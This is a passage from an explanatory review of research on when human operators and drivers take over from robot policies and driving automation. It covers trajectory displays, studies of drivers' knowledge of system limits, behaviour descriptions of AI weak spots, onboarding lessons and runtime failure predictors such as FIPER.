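Operators may step in late partly because they can't see what the policy is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the air around it. Like many current policies, the one in this system chooses a short sequence of actions at a time. Each sequence contains 30 actions and takes 1.5 seconds to carry out, and the policy makes a new plan every half second. For example, if the path leads towards the pot before the robot has picked up the carrot, the operator can take over before the gripper goes the wrong way. The display keeps updating during the takeover, so the operator can see when the policy has a sensible plan again.

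With five correction runs for each method, the new method averaged 70.3% success with one kind of policy, compared with 44.0% for *HG-DAgger*, and 76.9% with another, compared with 57.8%. The new method also trains the policy to prefer the operator's movements to the plans the operator rejected, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from earlier takeovers.

In a separate comparison, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones. Operators who take over late have to undo the robot's mistake first, and the policy can learn to make those corrective movements when nothing is wrong, much as Cowling's arm learned to copy its demonstrator's pauses.

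The headset shows the robot's next second and a half of movement as a line in the air, so the operator doesn't have to predict that movement. The line can show that the gripper will close around a carrot, but not whether the carrot will slip out.

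## Drivers who were told what their car could not do

People who supervise experimental robots usually have to discover a policy's weaknesses themselves, but drivers can read about some of their car's weaknesses in the owner's manual. Researchers have tested whether knowing about these weaknesses helps drivers take over in time.

Most of this research is about Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary, even if no alarm sounds. Some of it covers adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed, or Level 3 systems, which alert the driver to take over when they reach a limit.

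### Written rules and learned driving

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Typically, a radar measures the gap and conventional code calculates how hard to brake, so engineers can state many of the system's limits in advance. For example, a radar that mainly detects what is directly ahead may miss a motorcycle at the edge of the lane or lose track of the car in front on a bend.

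Systems that also steer rely more on learning. Tesla's Autopilot was meant mainly for motorways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended it to city streets. Both used trained networks to recognise lanes and vehicles, and a good deal of hand-written code to choose the car's movements. In 2024, Tesla replaced much of that code in FSD with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Such an end-to-end system is a learned policy much like those that control robot arms.

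The experiments with drivers mostly used cruise control or a car that researchers had set up to fail in a particular way. They are good evidence of how people act on a limit they have heard about, but weaker evidence of whether people could learn the limits of an end-to-end system, which may fail in situations that no manual describes.

### Half an hour behind another car

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. Each spent about 30 minutes in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and kept a steady distance behind a robot-controlled car, mostly at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around either an inflatable model of a car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

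The driver had about three seconds before reaching the object. It had also been visible on a bend 14 seconds before the point of impact, until the car in front hid it again.

| Experiment | Instruction | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Short, general instructions | 30 | None, because the car braked by itself |
| Second | Two-page manual on limits and responsibilities | 16 | 5 |
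| Third, with reminders to watch the road | Half-hour lesson with videos | 30 | 7 |
| Third, with reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Half-hour lesson with videos | 30 | 9 |

In the second and third experiments, the car did not respond to the object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it. This figure excludes the first experiment because nobody in it could crash.

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car in front swerved. In the later experiments, a message appeared on the dashboard when a driver looked away for too long. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for as long as eight seconds.

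The lesson in the third experiment covered the same failure that the drivers would face in the test. An instructor explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a video showed a case in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Most drivers took the lesson between one day and two weeks before the test. The drivers who took it crashed about as often as those who had only read the manual (27%, compared with 31%).

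However, the second experiment had only 16 people, so this comparison could easily have missed a large benefit. Every group whose car wouldn't brake also received detailed instruction, so the study can't show how many crashes the instruction prevented, only that it didn't prevent all of them.

Making drivers hold the wheel didn't help either. Seven of the nine people who crashed in that group had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

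### Why drivers who saw the object still hit it

Victor and colleagues conclude that many of these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. In interviews, drivers who crashed often said that they had trusted the car, or had thought at first that it would brake. On average, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among drivers who avoided the object. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and those who had just hit the object may have found trust the easiest explanation.

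The recordings of where drivers looked support part of this account. Of the 21 who crashed, 15 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. The other six, all in the third experiment, looked away at least once in that time. Only three of the 44 drivers in that experiment who didn't crash looked away. Inattention may have contributed to some crashes, but it can't explain most of them.

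Drivers can also look towards an object without noticing it. Four of the five people who crashed in the second experiment, and six of the 16 in the third, said they hadn't noticed the object before the car in front swerved. All of them had been looking towards it when it was visible on the bend. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes fail to notice what is in front of them, but they think a wrong prediction better explains the crashes.

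Once the car in front had swerved, even a brief wait was dangerous. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who relied on the brakes alone would have to apply them within about 1.8 seconds. Someone who spent the first second waiting to see whether the car would react would have less than a second left to brake.

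Many drivers seem to have waited. In the first experiment, the automatic braking began about a second after the car in front swerved, and only one of the 30 drivers had started to steer by then. In the third, 11 of the 16 people who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

Waiting was a bad decision even for a driver who had good reason to trust the car. If hitting the object is a thousand times as bad as swerving unnecessarily, the driver should take over whenever the chance of the car failing is above 1 in 1,000. After half an hour of faultless driving, a driver might feel 95% sure that the car would stop, but a 5% chance of failure is 50 times too high to justify waiting. Marvin's players faced the same kind of choice, with much smaller losses and no deadline.

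The crash rate on a real road could be quite different. The participants knew they were in a study, two test leaders rode with them, and the inflatable car didn't look real. Some of those who crashed in the second experiment said that it was a controlled test and that a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five had chosen not to intervene.

In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers didn't steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that drivers may regain their trust within 15 minutes. Drivers may also have wrongly learned from the drift that they could wait for the car to correct itself, because it returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds if they did nothing.

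### Describing the scene instead of the function

The wording of a warning can affect how well drivers use it. *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2020) compared two ways of teaching the same limits to people who had never used driving automation. A functional description gave the technical limit, such as the system's inability to recognise static objects on the road. A scenic description gave the situation a driver would see, such as a motorway lane closed because of objects on the road.

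The researchers also varied whether they told people explicitly that the system might fail to raise an alarm. This made four groups of 24. Everyone then drove 12 simulator trials, nine of which included an event the automation couldn't handle. The system gave an alarm for some of these events but not for others, such as a lane closure.

| Description of the limits | Safe interventions | Average reaction time |
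|---|---|---|
| Scenic | 95% | 2.0 seconds |
| Functional | 88% | 2.3 seconds |

Scenic descriptions cut the share of unsafe interventions from 12% to 5%. The difference in reaction time amounts to about 8 metres of travel at 100 km/h. A driver given a functional description has to work out that a row of cones is a static object and the system will therefore ignore it, while a driver who has learned the scene only has to recognise it. The people given a robot's reward weights as numbers had a similar difficulty, since they knew the rule but had to calculate its consequences.

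Drivers who were told explicitly about missing alarms, but only through functional descriptions, tended to rely on the automation too much. Explicit warnings worked better when they came with descriptions of scenes.

All four groups received some instruction, so the experiment can show the value of better wording but not of giving instruction at all. The trials also ran back to back, and drivers who face nine problems in 12 trials will expect trouble. In Victor and colleagues' study, by contrast, the car drove nearly perfectly for half an hour before the object appeared.

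The benefit of instruction may also fade. *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (2023) describes research by Zhou and colleagues on Level 3 automation, in which knowing the system's limits beforehand helped drivers respond faster and more successfully to the first takeover request. The advantage shrank after a few requests, which the paper attributes to forgetting. It may also have shrunk because drivers without the instruction caught up as they gained experience.

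*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites another experiment, by Boelhouwer and colleagues, in which drivers received information about a partly automated car. The information did not change their mental models enough to help them decide whether to take over or rely on the car.

### Strong and weak knowledge of cruise control

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, has sponsored several studies of what drivers know about adaptive cruise control. The first, *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020), compared people who understood the system well with people who didn't.

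The researchers gave 231 volunteers a quiz of four questions and invited only those with high or low scores. To widen the gap in knowledge, they gave the high scorers detailed lessons on the cruise control's limits and taught the low scorers little more than how to work the controls. Both groups drove a simulator for about 40 minutes. In three events, the cruise control failed to detect something ahead: a slow motorcycle, a set of roadworks and a car that had drifted towards the edge of the lane.

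| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Score on what the system does | 94% | 79% |
| Score on its limits | 92% | 47% |
| Had driven a car with adaptive cruise control | 18 of 39 | 3 of 39 |
| Hit the motorcycle | 2 | 5 |

Most of the questions about limits were true or false, so 47% is close to what guessing would produce. Yet 36 of the 39 people in the weak group said taking part had improved their knowledge.

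Better-informed drivers tended to switch off the cruise control sooner, but the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). They also stayed further from the obstacles, and this difference just reached significance (*p* = 0.04). The difference in collisions with the motorcycle could easily be due to chance.

Across both groups, people with higher knowledge scores reacted faster in all three events, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.36. The scores accounted for only about 10% to 13% of the variation in reaction time. Even this may overstate the effect of knowledge, because the groups also differed in experience. A driver who has used cruise control for years may react faster out of habit.

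Nearly everyone in both groups switched off the cruise control at the roadworks, and nobody hit anything. Drivers probably don't need to know how a radar works to slow down for cones across their lane. Knowledge seems to have mattered most with the motorcycle, which drivers might reasonably expect the system to detect. Drivers in the strong group were more likely to switch the system off in that event.

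### Six months with a new car

Many drivers learn about their car by using it. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The 37 people who completed the study answered the same questions six times over about six months.

Their scores on what the system does stayed near 90%. Scores on its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Confidence rose more clearly, from 70.6% to 84.1%.

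The knowledge and confidence scores aren't directly comparable. Carney and colleagues converted confidence ratings from 1 ("no confidence") to 4 ("high confidence") into percentages, so "moderate confidence" counts as 75% and even "no confidence" counts as 25%. The scores therefore can't show whether the average driver was overconfident. But at the end, 12 of the 37 drivers had weak knowledge but high confidence. They got 67% of the questions right and had a confidence score of 90%. Ten others got more than 90% right and had a confidence score of 94%, so asking drivers how sure they felt would hardly have distinguished the two groups.

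After six months, 27 of the owners drove the simulator through the same events as in the earlier study. Their knowledge scores didn't predict how quickly they reacted, but when Carney and colleagues added the drivers from the earlier study, higher scores went with faster reactions in all three events. These results don't necessarily conflict, because with only 27 people, a correlation as strong as the earlier ones would fail to reach significance more often than not.

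The owners reacted to the motorcycle more slowly than the drivers who had received detailed lessons. The two groups reacted about equally fast to the car at the edge of the lane, and both were faster than the weak group. The owners therefore seem to have learned something from six months of use, but less about the motorcycle than drivers who already knew the system fairly well learned from a short lesson.

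Carney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Beggiato and others in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months. Their knowledge of the system grew quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, but they seemed less aware of limits they had not observed directly.

In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), sixteen beginners drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, with five difficult situations in each session. One group faced only routine problems, while the other also faced rare failures. Understanding of the system improved with practice, and it improved more in the group that faced rare failures. That group also trusted the system less and found the driving more demanding.

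The study had only sixteen participants and measured understanding with a questionnaire. Still, it suggests that simulators could be useful, because they let drivers experience a rare failure without danger.

### What Tesla owners report

People who use automation every day say they are good at foreseeing its failures. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta about when they switched the systems off. Many said they took over before the car attempted a manoeuvre they didn't trust it to complete safely.

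Some of these accounts describe specific predictions. One user, waiting to turn right, saw a woman standing at a crossing and thought, "My car's gonna try to hit her." The light changed and the car turned towards her. Another expected trouble at intersections and prepared to take over at each one. Several switched the system off on unfamiliar roads, where they had not seen how it behaved.

In the later analysis of the same interviews, Nordhoff used software to count how often users mentioned each reason for switching off. The software searched the transcripts for pairs of key terms within ten words of each other. Actual or anticipated failure came up 138 times, behind only difficult turns (186) and objects or events on the road (149). These figures count mentions rather than people or takeovers, so one user could contribute several.

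The interviews also can't show how often users predicted failures correctly, because users, like the robot operators, rarely found out whether a takeover had been necessary. Some said the car might have managed without them. One recalled a near head-on collision but added, "I think that it would have corrected itself." The interviews don't provide a count of the failures that users didn't foresee, either. A person might remember ten correct predictions, forget 30 needless takeovers and never learn of the times when other drivers had to avoid the car.

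Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their participants through online Tesla communities. Of the participants, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Many probably paid far more attention to the software than a typical owner does.

People's reports of their own takeovers can be wrong. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, two of the six people who steered around the inflatable car didn't know they had. In the third, three of those who crashed said they had realised early that they needed to intervene.

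According to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, drivers whose behaviour was measured in another AAA study were less likely to use cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in heavy traffic or bad weather. The owners also commonly gave these conditions as reasons for switching the systems off. However, drivers may simply prefer to be in control when driving is stressful, whether or not they expect the system to fail.

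In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime and after dark lighting conditions*, drivers made their first manoeuvre in response to a hazard significantly later with Level 2 automation than when they drove themselves, and they were closer in time to a collision when they made it. In manual driving, most people had acted before the hazard fully developed.

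The Tesla owners may still be right despite these findings. A driver may be good at recognising a junction where the car always has trouble and still be slow to react when a pedestrian steps out on an ordinary street. The driver can predict the trouble at the junction well before arriving, but has to decide what to do about the pedestrian within seconds, before it's clear whether the car has detected them.

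### One week of motorway driving

In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) examined what people learn in their first week with Autopilot. Ten drivers who owned cars with adaptive cruise control but had never used Autopilot borrowed a Tesla Model S for their commute between two cities in Iowa. They had two training sessions on using the controls and could read about Autopilot's limits in the manual. The researchers told them to use Autopilot only on the divided highway.

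Nine of the ten then answered questions about what the car would do in various situations, most of which they hadn't encountered. Eight knew that they shouldn't use the system on an icy road, mostly because the car couldn't detect the lane markings.

The drivers did much worse when asked about city driving. This older version of Autopilot did not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights, but only two people knew this. Four thought it could handle all three, two didn't know, and one thought it could manage roundabouts and red lights but not intersections, which have no markings to follow.

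The mistakes are understandable. A car that has followed every bend on a motorway for a week looks capable of following a roundabout, much as a language model that answers hard questions looks capable of answering easy ones. The drivers had seen no evidence against this because they had driven only on the kind of road Autopilot was designed for. A driver who believes the car will stop at red lights may not learn otherwise until the first trip into town.

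Salehi and colleagues didn't observe anyone acting on these beliefs, and they caution that interview answers may not match behaviour. Only one of the nine said Autopilot was suitable for city driving, so some of those who overestimated what it could do might never have tried it there.

### Limits that change between runs

Teaching drivers a car's limits helps most when the car always does the same thing in the same situation. In track tests, the engineer Mary Cummings found that the same model of car behaved differently when it repeated a test. Such inconsistency makes the car's limits harder for a driver to learn, just as noise in Marvin's errors made the error rule much harder to learn.

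Suppose a car stops for a certain kind of obstacle nine times out of ten. A driver who meets one five times has a 59% chance of seeing the car stop every time, and would probably conclude that it always stops. Another driver of the same model might see it fail on the first day and conclude that it never stops. Both would be relying on real experience, and a manual would only need to tell them that the car may not stop.

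Gaspar and colleagues included that kind of warning in their questions. One true statement was that the system "may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane." A driver can know this and still be unable to predict whether the car will detect the next stopped vehicle. The sensible response is to brake early every time, but this seems less necessary each time the car detects a stopped vehicle.

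Software updates make a driver's earlier experience less reliable. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees tested every update on the same stretches of road and, if FSD Beta did something bad there several times, stopped using it until the next update. This is a reasonable way to find frequent faults, but it can easily miss rare ones, and the update may have introduced new faults on roads the owner didn't test.

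End-to-end driving systems behave variably, get frequent updates, and have limits that nobody can fully list. No published experiment appears to measure how well drivers predict such a system's failures on the road. The owners who say they can predict them were mostly describing software that Tesla has since replaced.

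## Describing failures in advance and warning of them at run time

A driver who has read about a car's limits still has to remember the relevant one when it applies. Developers can help by describing a system's weaknesses when they matter, or by building software that monitors the system and raises an alarm.

### Labels for a model's weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how well a model does on one kind of case. They hired 225 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, naming the kind of land in a satellite image, and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI system's answers, and 25 saw both the answers and the behaviour descriptions.

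The AI system was simulated, so the researchers could decide where it failed, as Bansal and colleagues had done with Marvin. Each person judged 30 cases. The system was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten were of two kinds on which it was weak, and it was right on two of the five cases of one kind and one of the five of the other. When the cases were reviews, the weak kinds were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A description appeared beside each of the ten weak cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance." Everyone who saw the system's answers had also read that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases.

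People who had both the answers and the descriptions did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and about 8 on birds. But the overall difference between them and people who saw only the answers wasn't significant on any task, so these results don't show that the descriptions themselves helped. On the satellite pictures, neither kind of help made a significant overall difference, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

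The review task suggests that people can make little use of a description even when it is accurate. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the system is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the system's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 right (87%) without reading any reviews. The participants averaged less than the system's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the system even when they knew it was probably wrong.

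The descriptions worked better for two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the system's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions removed this harm. Once people had a reason to doubt the answer, they could look at the woodpecker and decide for themselves. They couldn't do this with the reviews, because most people can't recognise a fake review by reading it. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people need some knowledge of the task to spot a model's errors.

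Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that descriptions made people rely more on the system in ordinary cases, where it was usually right. On ordinary reviews, people with descriptions scored about 7 points higher than people who saw only the system's answers, but that gap could be due to chance. Descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the system or how helpful they found it.

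Participants might have made better use of the descriptions with more practice. In the group that had them, accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each case, or roughly 18 points over the session.

### Finding regions of error and putting them into words

Cabrera and colleagues knew the weak spots because they had created them. With a real model, someone has to find the weak spots before describing them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to put an AI system's regions of error into words themselves, and only half of them did so accurately. The researchers therefore wrote a program to find and describe such regions.

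Their main task was to say whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an AI system that detects objects. The program's data came from 25 people who judged pictures both with and without the system's answers. For each picture, the program could compare the person's answer, the system's answer and the correct answer to determine whether people tended to rely on the system.

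The program next used CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of a snowy street and the words "a snowy street" get similar embeddings. Pictures with similar content also get similar embeddings, so one sentence can describe a whole group of them.

A region is one such neighbourhood. A picture with embedding *e*, for which the system gives answer *a*, belongs to the region if

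‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*.

Here *c* is the centre of the region and *γ* is its radius. The symbol ∘ means multiplying each difference from the centre by its own weight in *w*, so some differences between pictures can count more than others. Each region also has a rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it".

The program looks for the region and rule that would prevent the most mistakes. Suppose 100 pictures show empty roads at night. People working alone judge 60 of them correctly, and the AI judges 85 correctly. If people used the AI's answer on a randomly chosen fifth of the pictures, they would get 65 right on average (0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 60). If they followed the rule "use the AI's answer" on all of them, they would get 85 right, a gain of 20. A region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must be best for most of its pictures. After adding a region,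 the program recalculates the gains and searches for another.

These regions differ slightly from the system's error boundary. If the system is often wrong about snowy streets but people already ignore it there, a lesson about snowy streets would not help them, so the program searches for other regions.

To describe a region, the program gives a language model the captions of 15 pictures from inside the region and five from outside. The model writes a short description. To find pictures that don't fit it, the program picks the outside picture most similar to the description and the inside picture least similar to it. The program then adds their captions to the examples and has the model write a new description.

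In one example, the region covered empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. The program then found a similar picture outside the region, a busy city street at night. After two revisions, the description specified a clear, uncongested motorway.

A clear description can still describe the wrong region. Mozannar and colleagues tested the program on simulated people and AI systems whose strengths and weaknesses they had chosen. They scored how well its regions matched the true ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The program scored 0.02 on road pictures, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Older methods did about as badly.

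### Lessons before the task

Mozannar and colleagues turned ten regions into a course. In each lesson, a person judges one picture with the system's help and learns whether they and the system were right. The person then reads the region's description and rule, sees how accurate people and the system are there, and can look through more examples. At the end, the person repeats the lessons they got wrong. Unlike the demonstration-and-test loop for robot policies, the course states the rule outright.

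The researchers tested the lessons with 50 people in each condition, who judged 20 pictures. They also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions that GPT-3.5 had answered with short explanations. When a case fell into a region, some participants saw that region's rule and description beside it, either after the lessons or instead of them.

| | Road pictures | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
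| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after lessons, with rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI, no lessons, with rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | Not tested |

On the road pictures, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. This was the only significant improvement over people who had the AI system but no lessons.

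It's less clear that the descriptions and rules caused the improvement. The practice group worked through examples from regions found by an older method and got feedback, but never saw a description or a rule. This group didn't improve significantly, which Mozannar and colleagues take as evidence that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two groups' scores differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

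Showing rules on the screen didn't add to the benefit of the lessons. People given both the lessons and the rules used the system's answer on 67% of pictures and were about as accurate as the system alone. People given only the lessons used its answer on 26%.

The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants at answering them, and because its explanations often included statements that it couldn't answer, which already gave people a reason not to rely on it.

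All participants, including those who took no lessons, read a card giving the AI system's accuracy on several kinds of case. For road pictures, the system was 86% accurate when there was no traffic light but 62% accurate when there were one to four. These figures are hard to use, because a participant who knew how many lights there were wouldn't need the system's help. But they imply that the system misses lights more often than it reports lights that aren't there, so a participant should look again when it reports none.

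A measure of the system's uncertainty avoids this problem, because it applies to the case at hand. But *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) found that showing people how uncertain an AI system was did not improve their decisions or their mental models, compared with showing only its recommendations. As the title suggests, someone who learns that a system is unsure may still not know whether their own judgement is any better. People who also received guidance on what humans and the system could each do were significantly better at relying on themselves when that was the right choice, and their overall performance improved somewhat.

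### Predicting a robot's failure from its successes

Descriptions and lessons cover only the weak spots that someone has found, and engineers may not want to collect examples of failures that could damage the robot or its surroundings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure-prediction method that needs examples only of successful runs.

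FIPER works with generative policies, such as Diffusion Policy, which produce a short sequence of actions partly at random. It gives a warning when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and, at the same time, the policy's planned actions are persistently uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER gives each observation to two small networks. One, *g*, has random settings that never change. The other, *f*, learns to copy the output of *g*, but only on observations from successful runs. It copies well when an observation resembles those runs and badly when it doesn't, so the difference between the outputs,

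‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖,

shows how unfamiliar the observation *O* is. Both networks receive the image after the policy has processed it, so they can disregard changes that the policy itself ignores.

To measure uncertainty about actions, FIPER samples many plans from the policy for the same observation and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over different options. The distance between plans would be a misleading measure, because plans can be far apart and all be sensible. Suppose a robot can safely pass an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left or 10 to the right, and half of its plans go each way. The plans are far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans are instead spread evenly over eight positions between left and right, some would hit the obstacle. The entropy rises to 3 bits, even though the plans are closer together on average.

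One strange image or uncertain moment often does no harm, so FIPER adds up each score over the last few steps. It predicts failure if both totals are above their thresholds, which are based on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

Engineers can set the thresholds to guarantee a limit on false alarms. If they choose 5%, no more than 5% of successful runs should trigger a warning, provided that conditions stay the same as in the runs used to set the thresholds. This guarantee requires enough runs. With only ten successful runs, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next successful run will score higher than all of them, so even a threshold set at the highest score cannot guarantee the 5% limit.

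Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To cause failures, they changed things like the blocks' size or the chair's starting position. They compared three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Thresholds | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of warning |
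|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| Changing over time, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The first version gave the best combination of accuracy and speed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was 78%. Always predicting success would score 50% on this measure, however rare failures are. Balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. Römer and colleagues chose the settings that worked best across these same five tasks, so FIPER would probably do somewhat worse on a new one.

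The versions with a guarantee also flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, although the researchers had set the limit between 1% and 10%. The guarantee doesn't apply when conditions change, and the researchers deliberately changed them in many of the tests.

If a robot has a minute to finish a task, a warning 30% of the way through comes after 18 seconds and leaves up to 42 seconds to step in. But the 30% is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long before the mistake the warning came. If the robot knocks over its stack of blocks after 12 seconds, a warning at 18 seconds still counts as early, although an operator would already have seen the problem.

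### How many warnings are true

Whether an operator can rely on a warning also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Of 1,000 runs, 50 fail, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 successful runs. The chance that a flagged run will fail is therefore

45 / (45 + 95) = 32%.

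The detector is right about fewer runs than a guess that every run will succeed (about 900 of the 1,000, compared with 950). Most of its warnings are false, but 32% of runs with a warning fail, compared with 5% of all runs and 0.6% of runs without one.

As robots become more reliable, a smaller share of the warnings will be correct. The table shows this for the same detector and for the first version of FIPER, assuming their detection and false-alarm rates don't change.

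| Runs that fail | True warnings, detector above | True warnings, FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 72% |
| 20% | 69% | 39% |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 3% |

FIPER might do better than this in ordinary use, where fewer successful runs would involve unfamiliar objects or positions. If 5% of runs fail and the first detector still catches 90% of failures, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4.7% for half of its warnings to be correct.

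Frequent false warnings can make operators distrust the true ones. In the 5% example, there is a 31% chance that an operator's first three warnings will all be false. Cabrera and colleagues note that people who see alerts continuously may start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. An operator who ignores warnings will miss failures that the detector caught.

An operator who reacted to every warning would interrupt 95 successful runs to deal with 45 failures. That would still be worthwhile if preventing a failure did more than about twice as much good as interrupting a successful run did harm. But the operator wouldn't find out which warnings were true, and might come to see the detector as a nuisance even if it was useful.

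An operator may also rely too much on the detector when it gives no warning. The detector misses five of the 50 failures, and an operator who has learned that unflagged runs nearly always succeed may have stopped watching.

### Explaining a problem before or after it stops the robot

A warning from FIPER doesn't tell the operator what is wrong. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot that could explain its problem, sometimes before it had failed. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. It followed a program engineers had written step by step, so its behaviour wasn't learned.

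The researchers added checks to the program, such as one for whether the robot could reach the tray. If a check failed, the robot could explain the problem before attempting the step. Without these checks, it detected a problem only when a step failed.

In an online experiment, 186 people each watched three videos of a robot, in which the bin of screws was empty, someone moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach. Each video had a different kind of message. The basic message stated only that the robot couldn't complete its task, the reactive one named the step that had failed, and the proactive one gave the reason the robot wouldn't be able to continue. After each video, participants chose the cause of the problem from a list.

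| Cause of the problem | Correct with basic message | Correct with reactive message | Correct with proactive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People with proactive messages identified the cause most often, but this result partly reflects whether they understood the message, which gave them the cause. Knowing the cause could help an operator fix the problem, for example by refilling an empty screw bin or moving a distant tray.

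The reactive message could be misleading. When the bin was empty, the failed step was detecting a screw, and 52% of people who got this message concluded that the bin held screws that the robot couldn't see. Across the three problems, people who got reactive messages rated their confidence in their answers at 5.7 out of 7, nearly as high as the 6.0 for people who got proactive messages.

The proactive messages were both earlier and more informative, so the experiment can't show how much each difference helped. People's ratings of the timing don't settle this. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point, yet people were significantly more likely to agree that the reactive message came at an appropriate time, perhaps because its extra detail made the delay seem more reasonable.

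People also trusted the robot more with proactive messages, rating it 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for reactive messages and 3.7 for basic ones. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive messages. LeMasurier and colleagues measured only understanding and opinions because participants couldn't take control of the robot, so the results don't show whether earlier explanations lead to better takeovers.

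Engineers would also find it hard to add such checks to a learned policy. They can check whether a tray is within reach only if they thought of that problem beforehand. FIPER can respond to problems that nobody listed, but it can't identify them.

### Displays that reveal what a car has missed

A display could help a driver notice a silent failure by continuously showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the display doesn't mark them, the driver has a reason to take over.

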